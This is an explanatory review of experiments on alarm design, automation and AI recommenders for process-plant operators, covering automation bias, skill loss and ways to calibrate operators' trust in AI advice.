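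The researchers' Chemical Processing article, *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?*, reports that state-based alarming reduced the number of alarms from about 250 with the original system to about five. In some scenarios, the operators also had an automation program called safe park, which carried out most of the steps and reduced the moves they had to make from 120 to about eight. The article describes four scenarios, whereas the journal paper covers six and includes a third alarm design, ordinary rationalisation.

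After each scenario, the operators rated their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. The researchers also added up the gas flared between the first alarm and the moment the operator identified the faulty valve.

Operators reported less workload with safe park and with state-based alarms. The plant flared less gas with safe park, but flaring stayed about the same with state-based alarms. Chemical Processing puts the reductions in response time, workload and flaring at 35 to 70 per cent, but that range cannot apply to flaring with state-based alarms.

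The journal paper's abstract reports that alarm design significantly affected "operator workload and performance", but this result comes from a test that analysed the two outcomes together, which can be significant even if only workload changed. The paper's highlights list lower workload as the benefit of state-based alarms, and both lower workload and better performance as the benefits of automation.

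There are at least two possible reasons why flaring did not fall with the alarm count. The valve appeared closed on the display, so removing 245 other alarms may not have made the fault easier to see. Operators may also have largely ignored the alarms, because they already knew that the compressor had tripped and they had an emergency procedure for it.

The extra time that safe park gave operators was more useful. If each of the 112 moves it saved them would have taken ten seconds, they gained almost 19 minutes to look for the valve. However, some of the reduction in flaring may have come from the program isolating the plant faster rather than from operators finding the fault sooner.

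The test conditions probably affected both results. The researchers told the operators beforehand that a valve would fail. Operators get no such warning in a real upset, so having fewer alarms might make more difference then. The plant had also used safe park for about 20 years, so the operators were probably out of practice at making all 120 moves by hand. The test would therefore overstate how much the automation helps a crew used to working without it.

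Neither tool used AI. Safe park follows fixed logic that engineers wrote for a known event and tested on the simulator. It acts by itself, so the operator does not have to judge whether a recommendation is right. The experiment is therefore good evidence for preparing an automatic response to a well-understood trip, but weak evidence for software that chooses among many possible actions during an unfamiliar upset.

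### Four groups at a simulated formaldehyde plant

The formaldehyde-plant experiment did test an AI recommender, the one that combines an influence diagram with reinforcement-learning agents. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. The 92 volunteers, whose average age was 25, were mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, along with some doctoral students, professors and outsiders.

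The researchers divided them into four groups of 23, each with one more tool than the last.

| Group | Alarm colours | Written procedures | AI recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | On paper | No |
| 2 | By priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | By priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | By priority | On screen | Yes |

The comparison between Group 1 and Group 2 tested alarm prioritisation, not a smaller number of alarms. Amazu and colleagues call the change alarm rationalisation, but the display they describe coloured alarms yellow, orange or red by priority, and nobody reviewed which alarms should exist.

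Participants watched a five-minute video and then had 30 to 45 minutes of training on the process and its procedures. They wore eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch, and worked with three screens. They all handled the same three faults in the same order.

The participants faced the three faults that the recommender covers. The pressure control on the methanol tank failed first, then the nitrogen supply, and finally the cooling control, whose failure set off an alarm flood. Nobody could repair the cooling control from the control room, so the participants had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating until the scenario ended after 18 minutes.

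The order was fixed, so the flood always came last, when participants had more practice but were probably also more tired. This makes comparisons between scenarios less certain but does not bias comparisons between groups.

### Coloured alarms and on-screen procedures

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, analysed 87 of the participants and compared each group with the one before it. Coloured alarms made little difference in the two simpler scenarios. In the flood, Group 2 made significantly fewer errors than Group 1 (p = 0.034), where an error meant that the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm.

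Group 2 also kept the reactor stable significantly longer during the flood (p = 0.002), with each participant's time measured up to the full 18 minutes. Amazu and colleagues call this measure "response time" and at one point treat the longer times as a drawback, but by their own definition a longer time is better.

Observations from the sessions suggest why colour helped. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (2024), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues report that some members of Group 1 could not tell which alarm was critical and began with the wrong procedure. They went back to the right one only after the first had failed. In an alarm flood, this delays the response, and a wrong action may make the plant harder to recover.

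Group 2 also acknowledged and silenced more alarms during the flood. This could be a good or bad sign, since an operator may acknowledge many alarms because they are keeping up with them or because they do not know which one matters.

Moving the procedures from paper to screen had less effect. Group 3 finished adjusting the nitrogen valve sooner than Group 2 in the first scenario (p = 0.029), but the two groups' error rates in the alarm flood did not differ significantly (p = 0.555). Participants with coloured alarms and paper procedures found the procedures slightly more helpful, on average, than the other groups did.

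### How much faster people acted with the recommender

The mean times come from Mietkiewicz and colleagues, who compared 21 people with the recommender (their Group 2) and 21 without it (their Group 1). These appear to be Groups 4 and 3 of the full experiment, in which case the people without the recommender already had coloured alarms and on-screen procedures. One of the workload tables still has the labels G3 and G4, and the p-values for the response times are almost the same as those in the 2025 comparison of Groups 3 and 4.

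| Fault | What the researchers timed | Without recommender | With recommender | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | Switching the nitrogen valve to manual | 276 s | 107 s | Below 0.005 |
| Pressure control | Last adjustment of the valve | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| Nitrogen supply | Switching the nitrogen valve to manual | 267 s | 63 s | Below 0.005 |
| Nitrogen supply | Switching to the backup supply | 361 s | 155 s | Below 0.005 |
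| Cooling control, with flood | Switching the cooling water to manual | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| Cooling control, with flood | Keeping the reactor stable (longer is better) | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

The recommender's clearest practical benefit came when the nitrogen supply failed. With it, participants switched to the backup nearly three and a half minutes sooner, and the consequences for the tank were milder (p = 0.004). In the pressure-control scenario, participants with the recommender switched the valve to manual almost three minutes sooner and cleared the low-pressure alarm significantly faster, but they completed their adjustments only 80 seconds sooner, which could be due to chance. Nearly everyone in all four groups succeeded in that scenario, so the extra speed had little effect on the outcome.

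The recommender saved time partly because it listed only the necessary actions, whereas the on-screen procedure began with troubleshooting steps. It also gave its advice early, sometimes by the second minute, and some participants fixed the fault before any alarm sounded. At least some of the gain probably came from receiving information sooner, as in the early-warning experiment by Adhitya and colleagues.

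Individual results varied widely around the averages. In the first scenario, participants with the recommender took an average of 107 seconds to switch the valve to manual, with a standard deviation of 131 seconds. Without the recommender, the standard deviation was only 46 seconds. Times cannot be negative, so most participants with the recommender must have been fast and a few very slow. For example, if 16 people took 40 seconds and five took 320, the mean would be 107 seconds and the standard deviation 122. A plant that planned around the 107-second average would overestimate how quickly its slowest operators respond.

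Other experiments have found similar gains in speed. Mietkiewicz and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Hsieh and others in which graduate students acted as nuclear plant operators. Software that helped them find the right procedure for an abnormal event reduced their decision time, errors and workload. The study did not measure situation awareness.

### Why the flood is a different case

In the flood, the recommender made no significant difference to the error rate (p = 0.176). Participants with the recommender kept the reactor stable for 108 seconds less on average than those without it, although this difference could also be due to chance. The software was less useful here because its first suggestion, adjusting the cooling water by hand, could not solve the problem, and its next was to call the supervisor. Participants then had to manage a changing temperature for many minutes, which is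 harder than making one correct switch.

The supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the others, but according to Amazu and colleagues, none did so exclusively. Even correct instructions from a person were hard to follow while other alarms kept arriving, so it is not surprising that a suggestion box did little better.

The recommender may help during an alarm flood even though the experiment found no significant effect. If 36 per cent of people succeed without it, the success rate would have to rise to about 77 per cent for an experiment with 21 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A smaller improvement could still be valuable to a plant.

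Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to the data, and the models disagree about which group did best in the flood.

| Estimated chance of success in the flood | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

Coloured alarms with paper procedures rank well ahead in the network. The recommender ranks first in the regression, but this may be because the regression treats the group number as a single quantity, which assumes that each added tool changes the odds of failure by the same amount in the same direction. The regression therefore cannot easily show a benefit from colour followed by a loss from the next tool. The network does not have this restriction, but its estimates come from only about 20 people per group, so the difference between 52 and 31 per cent is roughly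 five people.

The experiment also did not test the recommender with white alarms or paper procedures, so the results measure only how much it added for people who already had better alarms and procedures. It might help more or less in a control room without them.

### Which results are reliable

Amazu and colleagues ran 96 significance tests in the 2025 paper and did not correct for multiple comparisons. If none of the tools had any effect, about five tests would be expected to give a p-value below 0.05. Twenty-five did, so many of the effects are probably real, but it is not obvious which.

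A strict correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0005. The faster reactions and recoveries with the recommender in the two simpler scenarios meet this threshold, but the reduction in errors with coloured alarms does not. That reduction would also miss the threshold of 0.017 that results from counting only the three tests of that group's error rate, one for each scenario. Colour coding is cheap and has a plausible benefit, so a plant need not wait for stronger evidence before using it. But a larger experiment is needed to support the claim that it beats an AI recommender in an alarm flood.

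The accuracy results are best left out. Amazu and colleagues define accuracy as the squared difference between a participant's setting and the middle of the range in the written procedure, so a higher score means a larger error. For example, if the range is 4 to 7, the middle is 5.5, so a setting of 5.6 scores 0.01 and a setting of 7 scores 2.25.

The researchers report that participants were more accurate with the recommender when the nitrogen supply failed. Their summary table lists this result as a higher value, and if that value is the squared error, the recommender made people less accurate. The same ambiguity affects their finding that people with white alarms were more accurate in the flood. The researchers also replaced six missing scores with zero, which is a perfect score on this scale. A participant who followed the recommender's setting could also score badly for departing from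 the written procedure, even if that setting was better for the plant.

In the first two scenarios, the overall performance measure ranks people by how fast they recovered and labels the slower half "poor". This makes it useful for comparing groups, but it cannot show how many people were fast enough to keep the plant safe.

### Did the recommender reduce situation awareness?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured situation awareness in two ways. During each scenario, an experimenter asked participants what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next, without pausing the simulator, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. After the scenario, participants rated their own awareness on the SART questionnaire.

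Participants with the recommender scored significantly lower on the live questions, but the two groups' self-ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that those with the recommender relied too heavily on it, while those who worked through the full procedure came to understand the situation better.

This is plausible, since the recommender leaves out the troubleshooting steps that help a person work out the cause. It would also explain why self-ratings stayed the same, because people often do not know what they have missed. But the two groups were asked different live questions. Participants without the recommender had to say which alarm to check first and why. For those with it, the listed question asks what the AI system was about. The second question differed in a similar way. A lower score may therefore partly reflect a vaguer question.

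Most participants answered the first question around the sixth minute, but Amazu and colleagues report that those with the recommender sometimes got it in the second, when they had seen much less of the upset. The experimenters who scored the answers also knew which group each person was in. Some participants found the questions intrusive when they were short of time or faced many alarms.

The answers to the third question are the best evidence that awareness really fell. It asked everyone what would change in the plant after the action they had just taken, and why. The question seems to correspond to the score Mietkiewicz and colleagues call "intervention", which was also significantly lower with the recommender. An operator who cannot predict what an action will do is less likely to notice if it fails.

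It is less clear whether lower scores on the live questions led to more errors. When Amazu and colleagues added the awareness measures to a model of who failed, the self-rating was a strong predictor, but the live score was not selected. However, participants rated themselves after the scenario, when many probably knew how it had gone, so failing may have lowered their ratings, rather than poor awareness causing them to fail.

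In a better test, both groups would answer the same three questions at the same points in the upset. Scorers would grade the answers from recordings, without knowing which operators had used the recommender.

### Workload and stress

The results of Mietkiewicz and colleagues give little support to their conclusion that the recommender reduced workload. The groups did not differ significantly in overall NASA-TLX score, mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort or perceived performance. Only frustration was significantly lower with the recommender (p = 0.02 or 0.04, depending on the test).

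With six separate ratings, a result like this could easily be chance. If the recommender had no effect and the ratings were independent, there would still be a 26 per cent chance that at least one rating would have a p-value below 0.05. Being told what to do could also plausibly lower operators' frustration without reducing their workload.

The smartwatch data are no clearer. Average heart rate was lower with the recommender, but the p-value was 0.05 on one test and 0.09 on another. Skin temperature and electrodermal activity, a measure of sweating, did not differ significantly. The researchers had usable data from only 31 people and did not adjust for their normal heart rates, so a few participants with naturally low heart rates could have produced the lower average.

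In the ethylene experiment, by contrast, the reduction in workload was statistically significant. Those operators received five alarms instead of 250, or made eight moves instead of 120. The formaldehyde recommender did not directly remove any alarms or actions. It added another box to a screen that already showed the alarm list, procedures and a production graph.

### How far people trusted the advice

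Operators who have a recommender do not always use it. Amazu and colleagues observed that many participants in Group 4 relied on the on-screen procedures instead of the AI's suggestions. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had too little time to follow the full procedure. Several did not notice the suggestion at first, and others skipped important steps in it.

Following both the procedure and the AI recommender also caused problems. The recommender's steps were a shortened version of the procedure, adapted to the situation, so the two did not always seem to match. Some participants thought they conflicted, became confused and stopped using the AI. Their trust fell even when the two differed only in level of detail.

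These are the researchers' observations, without counts of how many people did each thing. They also mean the times in the table show the effect of having the recommender available, not of following its advice. The effect of availability is closer to what installing a recommender in a plant would produce, but the cause of the slow responses is hard to identify because slow participants may have missed the suggestion, distrusted it or tried to check it first.

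The screen design was part of the problem. At first, participants had no button to confirm they had accepted a suggestion, and some went back to the procedures out of frustration. One participant tried to close a diagram and instead pressed the emergency shutdown button, which was the same shade of blue. Better screens might therefore improve the results without any change to the AI.

Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators rely on their own judgement first and choose when to see the AI's suggestion. This could help preserve awareness but would lose some of the time saved. When the nitrogen supply failed, people with the recommender switched to the backup 207 seconds sooner on average. If they had worked on the problem for two minutes before opening the suggestion, they might have lost more than half of that time. Whether this delay is acceptable depends on how long the operator has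 to act before the consequence occurs.

Experienced operators might also use the advice differently. They already know the usual response to many faults, so a recommender may save them less time than it saved students with less than an hour of training. They may also be quicker to reject poor advice, or more willing to leave routine decisions to software that has often been right. The results from the 11 ethylene operators don't show whether any of this happens, because those operators worked with fixed automation.

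### Better displays as an alternative

A plant can also help its operators by redesigning their displays. Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* describes a 2004 study of displays that follow the principles of the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium. Two groups of ethylene operators used realistic simulators to solve matching scenarios drawn from past incidents at the site. One group had traditional displays and the other had the new ones.

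Chemical Processing reports that the new displays outperformed the traditional ones. The participants were working operators, and the displays didn't use AI. But the two groups of operators came from different plants, so differences in training or experience may account for part of the improvement.

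## What happens when the advice is wrong, late or missing?

When advice helps operators act sooner, it can also make them act sooner on a wrong diagnosis. In one laboratory version of a control-room task, 18 of 42 people followed a diagnostic aid the first time it was wrong, while 13 of 14 people without the aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Operators can also miss a fault because the software doesn't flag it, or reject good advice after a series of false warnings. If the software stops giving advice, they may lack the practice or the understanding of the situation to take over.

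### One stuck sensor, four failures

Suppose a drum removes liquid from gas before it reaches a compressor, because liquid would damage the compressor. The drum holds 10 cubic metres and is normally half full, with liquid flowing in and out at 30 cubic metres an hour. A controller reads the level sensor and adjusts the outlet valve to keep the level steady. Then the sensor sticks at 50 per cent, and soon afterwards the flow into the drum rises to 42 cubic metres an hour. The controller does not open the valve further because the reading has not changed, so the drum gains 12 cubic metres an hour, or 2 per cent of its volume a minute.

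The high-level alarm at 70 per cent should sound after ten minutes, but it uses the same sensor, so it stays silent. The safety shutdown system has its own sensor and stops the compressor at 90 per cent, after 20 minutes. Until then, the only sign of trouble on the operator's screens is the difference between two flow meter readings, 42 in and 30 out.

In the first version of this upset, the software detects that the level reading and the two flow readings are inconsistent. It wrongly treats the level reading as correct, diagnoses a faulty inlet flow meter and recommends carrying on while a technician recalibrates it. If the operator follows this advice, which researchers call an error of commission, the drum keeps filling and the technician goes to the wrong instrument.

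Suppose the software only compares each reading with its limits, and so displays nothing. The operator therefore assumes all is well and never compares the flows, which is an error of omission. Late advice can have the same result. If the correct diagnosis appears after 17 minutes and the operator needs four minutes to get the feed cut, the compressor trips anyway.

The software might also correctly report after three minutes that the level sensor is stuck, but have already made the same report six times that month when the level was simply steady, so the operator dismisses the seventh warning. This is likely even with a fairly accurate detector, because most warnings of a rare fault are false.

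Finally, the operator may work out after 12 minutes that the sensor has stuck and that the true level is 74 per cent. The operator now has to control the outlet valve by hand and estimate the level from the two flows, a job the controller has done for years. The operator opens the valve to let out 60 cubic metres an hour and leaves it there too long. The level falls by 3 percentage points a minute, and the drum is empty 25 minutes later, while the display still shows 50 per cent.

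Automation bias is the tendency to act on automated advice, or to do nothing when no advice appears, without checking other available evidence. It leads to errors of commission when the advice is wrong and errors of omission when the advice is missing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people make both errors with conventional automation in aviation and monitoring tasks, and there is evidence of automation bias with AI too, including in medical diagnosis. The operator who dismisses the seventh warning has the opposite problem, which would get worse if a measure against automation bias only made people more suspicious of the software.

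### How many people follow a wrong diagnosis

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulation called AutoCAMS, in which participants supervise the life-support system of a space capsule. Automatic controls regulate oxygen, pressure and other conditions until a valve, sensor or other part fails. The participant then has to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected system by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. The job is similar to that of a chemical plant operator.

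The participants were 56 engineering students, in four groups of 14. One group had no aid. A second had an aid that named the fault, a third had one that also listed the necessary actions, and a fourth had one that carried out those actions once the participant confirmed the diagnosis. They all trained for several hours the day before. The researchers told those with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis.

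The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly over about two hours. The nineteenth diagnosis was wrong.

| Help from the aid | Mean time to a correct diagnosis, aid right | Wrong on the nineteenth fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | Longer than with any aid | 1 of 14 |
| Names the fault | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Also lists the actions | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Also carries them out after confirmation | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 |

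The three aids did not differ significantly on the nineteenth fault, but with 14 people in each group, only a very large difference would have been significant. The difference between having an aid and not having one is much clearer.

Participants with an aid still made fewer mistakes overall. They correctly diagnosed nearly all of the first 18 faults and about 98 per cent of all 19, compared with about 91 per cent in both cases for the group without an aid. An aid with this record could be worth having if its errors fell on minor faults, but the higher average would not make up for errors on the one fault that can cause a release.

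The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis varies widely between experiments. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with a similar life-support task, in which 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed the wrong diagnosis. They also describe a test by Sarter and Schroeder with pilots whose aircraft were icing up. The pilots made more correct decisions with an aid than without one when the aid was right, but fewer when it was wrong. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a response as well as naming the kind of icing.

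### Looking without seeing

Only some of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis did so because they had stopped checking. In AutoCAMS a participant has to click on a reading to see it, so the computer recorded what each person looked at. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

People who caught the aid's mistake slowed down when the readings did not fit its diagnosis. Those who missed it spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right.

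A second experiment tested whether participants had taken in the readings they checked. It used 88 new students and the most automated aid, which again gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. This time the simulation stopped as soon as the participant accepted or rejected the diagnosis, and the researchers asked what the readings had been. Eleven participants followed the aid, six of them without checking everything. Of the five who had checked everything, four could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Only one participant knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

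A plant's record of which displays an operator opened is therefore weak evidence that the operator checked the advice. An operator at the drum could open the flow display, glance at two ordinary-looking numbers and close it. A prompt to type in both flows and their difference would be harder to answer without thinking, although nobody tested that in these experiments.

Participants in the first experiment also checked less thoroughly when the check was harder. They completed 98 per cent of the check when two readings were enough to confirm a diagnosis, but 91 per cent when they also had to change something in the system and watch the result. Those who skipped this extra step were mainly in the group whose aid carried out the actions.

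### When operators turn advice down

People also reject a lot of good advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer, saw an AI suggestion and could then switch. The study is evidence about AI advice in general, not about control rooms.

| Participants | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Switched when they were right and the AI was wrong |
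|---|---|---|
| With experience of AI | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Without | 51.0% | 40.2% |

Experienced users were less likely than less experienced users to follow the AI's wrong advice, but also somewhat less likely to accept its correct advice when they were wrong themselves. Both groups ignored the AI about half the time when it could have kept them from making a mistake.

Operators in chemical plants may reject advice because they cannot see the reason for it. Advanced process control software continually adjusts many controllers at once to keep a unit near its most profitable operating point. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, says of advisers for this software that if operators see something they cannot explain, "the operator is obligated to turn it off", because the operator's job is to keep the plant safe and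 running.

This is one engineer's experience, with no count of how often it happens. Dow had tried one vendor's AI adviser on a couple of applications, with mixed results, and had not yet given it to operators. Switching off an adviser is not necessarily a mistake, because an operator who cannot check a recommendation but is responsible for the result has good reason to refuse it.

Ashcraft also worries that a less experienced operator will carry out a recommendation without asking why the unit is underperforming. A fouled heat exchanger, a plugging instrument and a change in the feed can all produce the same symptom, but a control adjustment that is safe for one cause may be harmful for another.

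Trust is calibrated when it matches the aid's reliability, but operators need more than an overall accuracy figure to calibrate theirs. Suppose software diagnoses 100 faults and gets all 90 equipment faults and 5 of the 10 sensor faults right. Its accuracy is 95 per cent, but the operator should nearly always accept its diagnosis when the fault is in the equipment and give it only even odds when the fault is in a sensor. This is difficult in practice because the software may report a sensor fault as an equipment fault. Bullemer and Reising, in *Managing Human Reliability*, report that staff at five plants visited in 1993 and 1994 often found instrument failures hard to distinguish from real upsets even without AI.

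### The hardest cases with the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mainly about process plants, makes the classic argument about skill loss. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

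People cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The AutoCAMS participants similarly looked at readings without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

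Taking over is difficult because skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions. One who is out of practice tends to overshoot, and then has to work out whether the fault or the last correction is causing the swings. The operator also starts without a feel for what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators on manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but an emergency leaves no time for that. A takeover also usually means that something unusual is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

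Bainbridge also pointed out that someone following instructions reacts more slowly and less smoothly than someone who can work out the sequence alone, and gets no practice at working it out. A recommender that handles common faults well could therefore leave its users less prepared for the one it gets wrong. The first operators of an automated plant may not show this, because they still have skills from running it by hand that their successors never had the chance to learn.

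Some evidence from working plants supports this. Bullemer and Reising report that several operators said it was hard to stay knowledgeable about controlling the process when advanced control was running it. Dave Strobhar, a human-factors engineer quoted by Chemical Processing, said operators grew rusty for the same reason, and described how two of them responded to an equipment failure on the same type of unit. When a fan belt broke on a cooler, one operator realised that the software would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed. That operator adjusted the software to hold the feed steady and had the unit back to normal within 20 minutes. The other operator could say only that the software had cut the feed, not why.

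In the first AutoCAMS experiment, participants whose aid had carried out repairs for them lost a little skill after just two hours. When everyone went back to working without an aid at the end, these participants were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen in range than they had been at the start, while those who had carried out the repairs themselves were considerably better. All three groups diagnosed faults as well as before, or better, even though the aid had been naming the faults. The loss was limited to the task people had stopped doing, but two hours may be far too short to show what happens over years.

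### Does more automation make its failures worse?

Some help can benefit operators even if Bainbridge's argument is right. In the same experiment, the two groups that received a diagnosis but still acted for themselves reported less workload while using the aid and kept improving at manual control. Automation that relieves an overloaded operator, like the automatic shutdown steps at the ethylene plant, could also improve awareness by leaving the operator more attention for understanding the upset.

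Researchers have tried to settle this by comparing degrees of automation (DOA). The degree is higher if the software does more of a task, or covers later stages such as choosing and carrying out the response. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their own meta-analysis of 18 experiments. At higher degrees of automation, people performed better and reported less workload as long as the automation worked. When it failed, they performed worse, and they also had less situation awareness. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

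Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how people performed after the automation broke down. Performance fell most when an aid chose the action as well as making the diagnosis, but that comparison rests on just two experiments, both with students using AutoCAMS. It also covers only aids that stopped working, not aids that gave wrong advice. In the 2012 experiment, people with more automation were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis.

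In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the effect among crews of licensed nuclear operators on a full simulator of their control room. Situation awareness rose with more automation, although it had been predicted to fall, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear. In a separate article, they argue that complex plants differ in kind from simple laboratory tasks, so results from one cannot predict behaviour in the other.

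Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested automation failure, because the software that guided the crews through procedures never failed. Instead, a valve failed in the simulated plant, and good software should help operators with that. They also objected that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. An operator can know that a drum's level matters and still be wrong about how full it is. With eight crews in each condition, the study might also have missed a real effect on performance, and the operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them less involved.

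The nuclear result is still some of the best available evidence that trained crews can use automated procedures without losing awareness when the procedures work correctly. It does not show how crews would cope if a procedure were wrong. The closest evidence for AI recommenders is the formaldehyde experiment, where the participants, mostly students, scored lower on live awareness questions.

### Explanations and stated confidence

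If operators reject advice they cannot explain, the system could explain it to them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), another study of AI advice in general, found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16 per cent. Someone who would otherwise be right 60 per cent of the time would then be right about 63 or 64 per cent of the time. The evidence is borderline, because the confidence interval runs from no improvement to a 33 per cent increase in the odds, and the reported p-value of 0.025 is for a one-sided test, equivalent to about 0.05 for a two-sided test.

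The explanations did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong, because they had about the same effect on whether people followed the AI in either case. On this evidence, explanations might stop Dow's operators from switching the software off, but would not keep an operator from following the wrong diagnosis at the drum.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that also reviews research on people, cites findings that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. At the drum, "the inlet meter is reading high because the level is steady" sounds reasonable but gives the operator nothing to check. If the advice were "The inlet meter shows 42; compare it with the outlet meter on the unit upstream", the operator could test it in ten seconds and would find the mistake.

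People can also accept a flawed explanation after examining it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on judging feedback from tutors, describes earlier research in which most people who saw a faulty explanation for a correct decision tried to make sense of it instead of doubting the decision. Misleading pictures often persuaded people more than errors in text did, and the two together could mislead them further. It is still an assumption that a fluent but wrong explanation would deceive a plant operator under time pressure, as *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) acknowledges about its own argument.

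There is less evidence on stated confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, cites research showing that high stated confidence can increase trust. This helps only if the confidence is accurate. Of 50 recommendations marked as 90 per cent certain, about 45 should turn out to be right, and a plant can check this against its own records. Even if the records match, the stated confidence may be wrong in the worst case. If a level sensor sticks and the software's model does not include that fault, the software could report 95 per cent confidence that the flow meter is to blame.

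### Showing the evidence and asking first

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested the effect of showing people raw information about a situation before giving them advice. The participants, who took part online, were not a trained workforce, and their task was to decide whether to land a probe on Mars, not to run a process plant. Some saw only charts of the proposed landing. Others first saw the positions of the navigation satellites, the weather and the probe's angle of entry, and some of this second group also had to answer a question about each.

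In one part of the study, 90 people made ten decisions each with advice from an AI that was right only 60 per cent of the time. Participants who saw the situation first agreed with wrong advice significantly less often (p = 0.0006), and those who also answered questions agreed with it about 40 per cent of the time. Participants who saw the situation first also reported more effort and mental demand. Asking them to rate each landing chart as good, bad or uncertain made no significant difference.

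The AI in this experiment failed only in certain weather, and the evidence shown to participants included the weather. The evidence worked at least in part because it covered what the AI was getting wrong. For the drum, a display of the two flows would do the same, while a larger graph of the level would only show a convincing flat line. Participants also had no time limit, whereas an operator in an upset would have to read the extra information within the allowable response time.

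A related idea is to ask operators for their own diagnosis before showing them the software's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance, but does not quantify the effect. Srivastava and colleagues asked every participant to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, so their experiment cannot show how much this helped. Participants still ended up agreeing with wrong advice fairly often, so deciding first is not a complete protection, although some of them had probably made the same mistake on their own.

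Checking the advice takes time and effort. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. There is time for a one-minute first diagnosis at the drum, which takes 20 minutes to reach its trip, but at the hypothetical reactor it would use most of the 90 seconds the operator had to spare.

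### Practising on failures

The largest measured effect in a process-control task came from letting people see the aid fail. In the second AutoCAMS experiment, the aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it failed at the end, 2 of these 44 students (5 per cent) followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 (20 per cent) who had not seen it fail before. The effect depends on a difference of seven people.

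The early failure sharply reduced trust, which recovered slowly over the correct diagnoses that followed. Participants who experienced it kept checking thoroughly even as their trust returned. They looked at 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent in the other group, and did not take significantly longer to respond. People followed the wrong advice in the final failure about as often after 5 correct diagnoses (6 of 44) as after 20 (5 of 44).

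This is a cheap remedy for a plant that already has a training simulator. Instructors can include a few upsets in which the recommender is wrong, silent or switched off, and let operators discover the failure for themselves. But the experiment continued for only a couple of hours after the first failure, so it doesn't show how often operators would need refresher training. Bainbridge also warned against making a live system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

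A simulator can reproduce only the failures that somebody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general strategies for extreme situations rather than specific responses. For the drum, one such strategy would be to compare inflow with outflow whenever the level matters, even when the software reports nothing wrong. To keep up their manual skills, operators could control the process by hand for a short time each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator.

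## How much can decision support change the chance that an operator fails?

A safety study requires an estimate of the chance that an operator fails to deal with an alarm, which experiments on average response times do not provide. For a straightforward alarm, one widely used method puts this chance at about 1 per cent in calm operation and 10 to 50 per cent in an alarm flood, so advice could reduce it much more in a flood. But these estimates are based on little data, and even accurate software can increase the chance of failure if it makes its mistakes on the same faults that mislead operators.

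### Estimating the chance of failure for one alarm

A human error probability is the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions. SPAR-H, which the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US nuclear regulator, is one of the simpler ways to estimate it. The method divides a task into diagnosis, which covers all the thinking, and action, such as turning a switch. It starts with a failure probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action.

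The analyst then adjusts both numbers for eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes such as shift handovers. Each factor has a multiplier, which stays at 1 unless the factor clearly affects the task.

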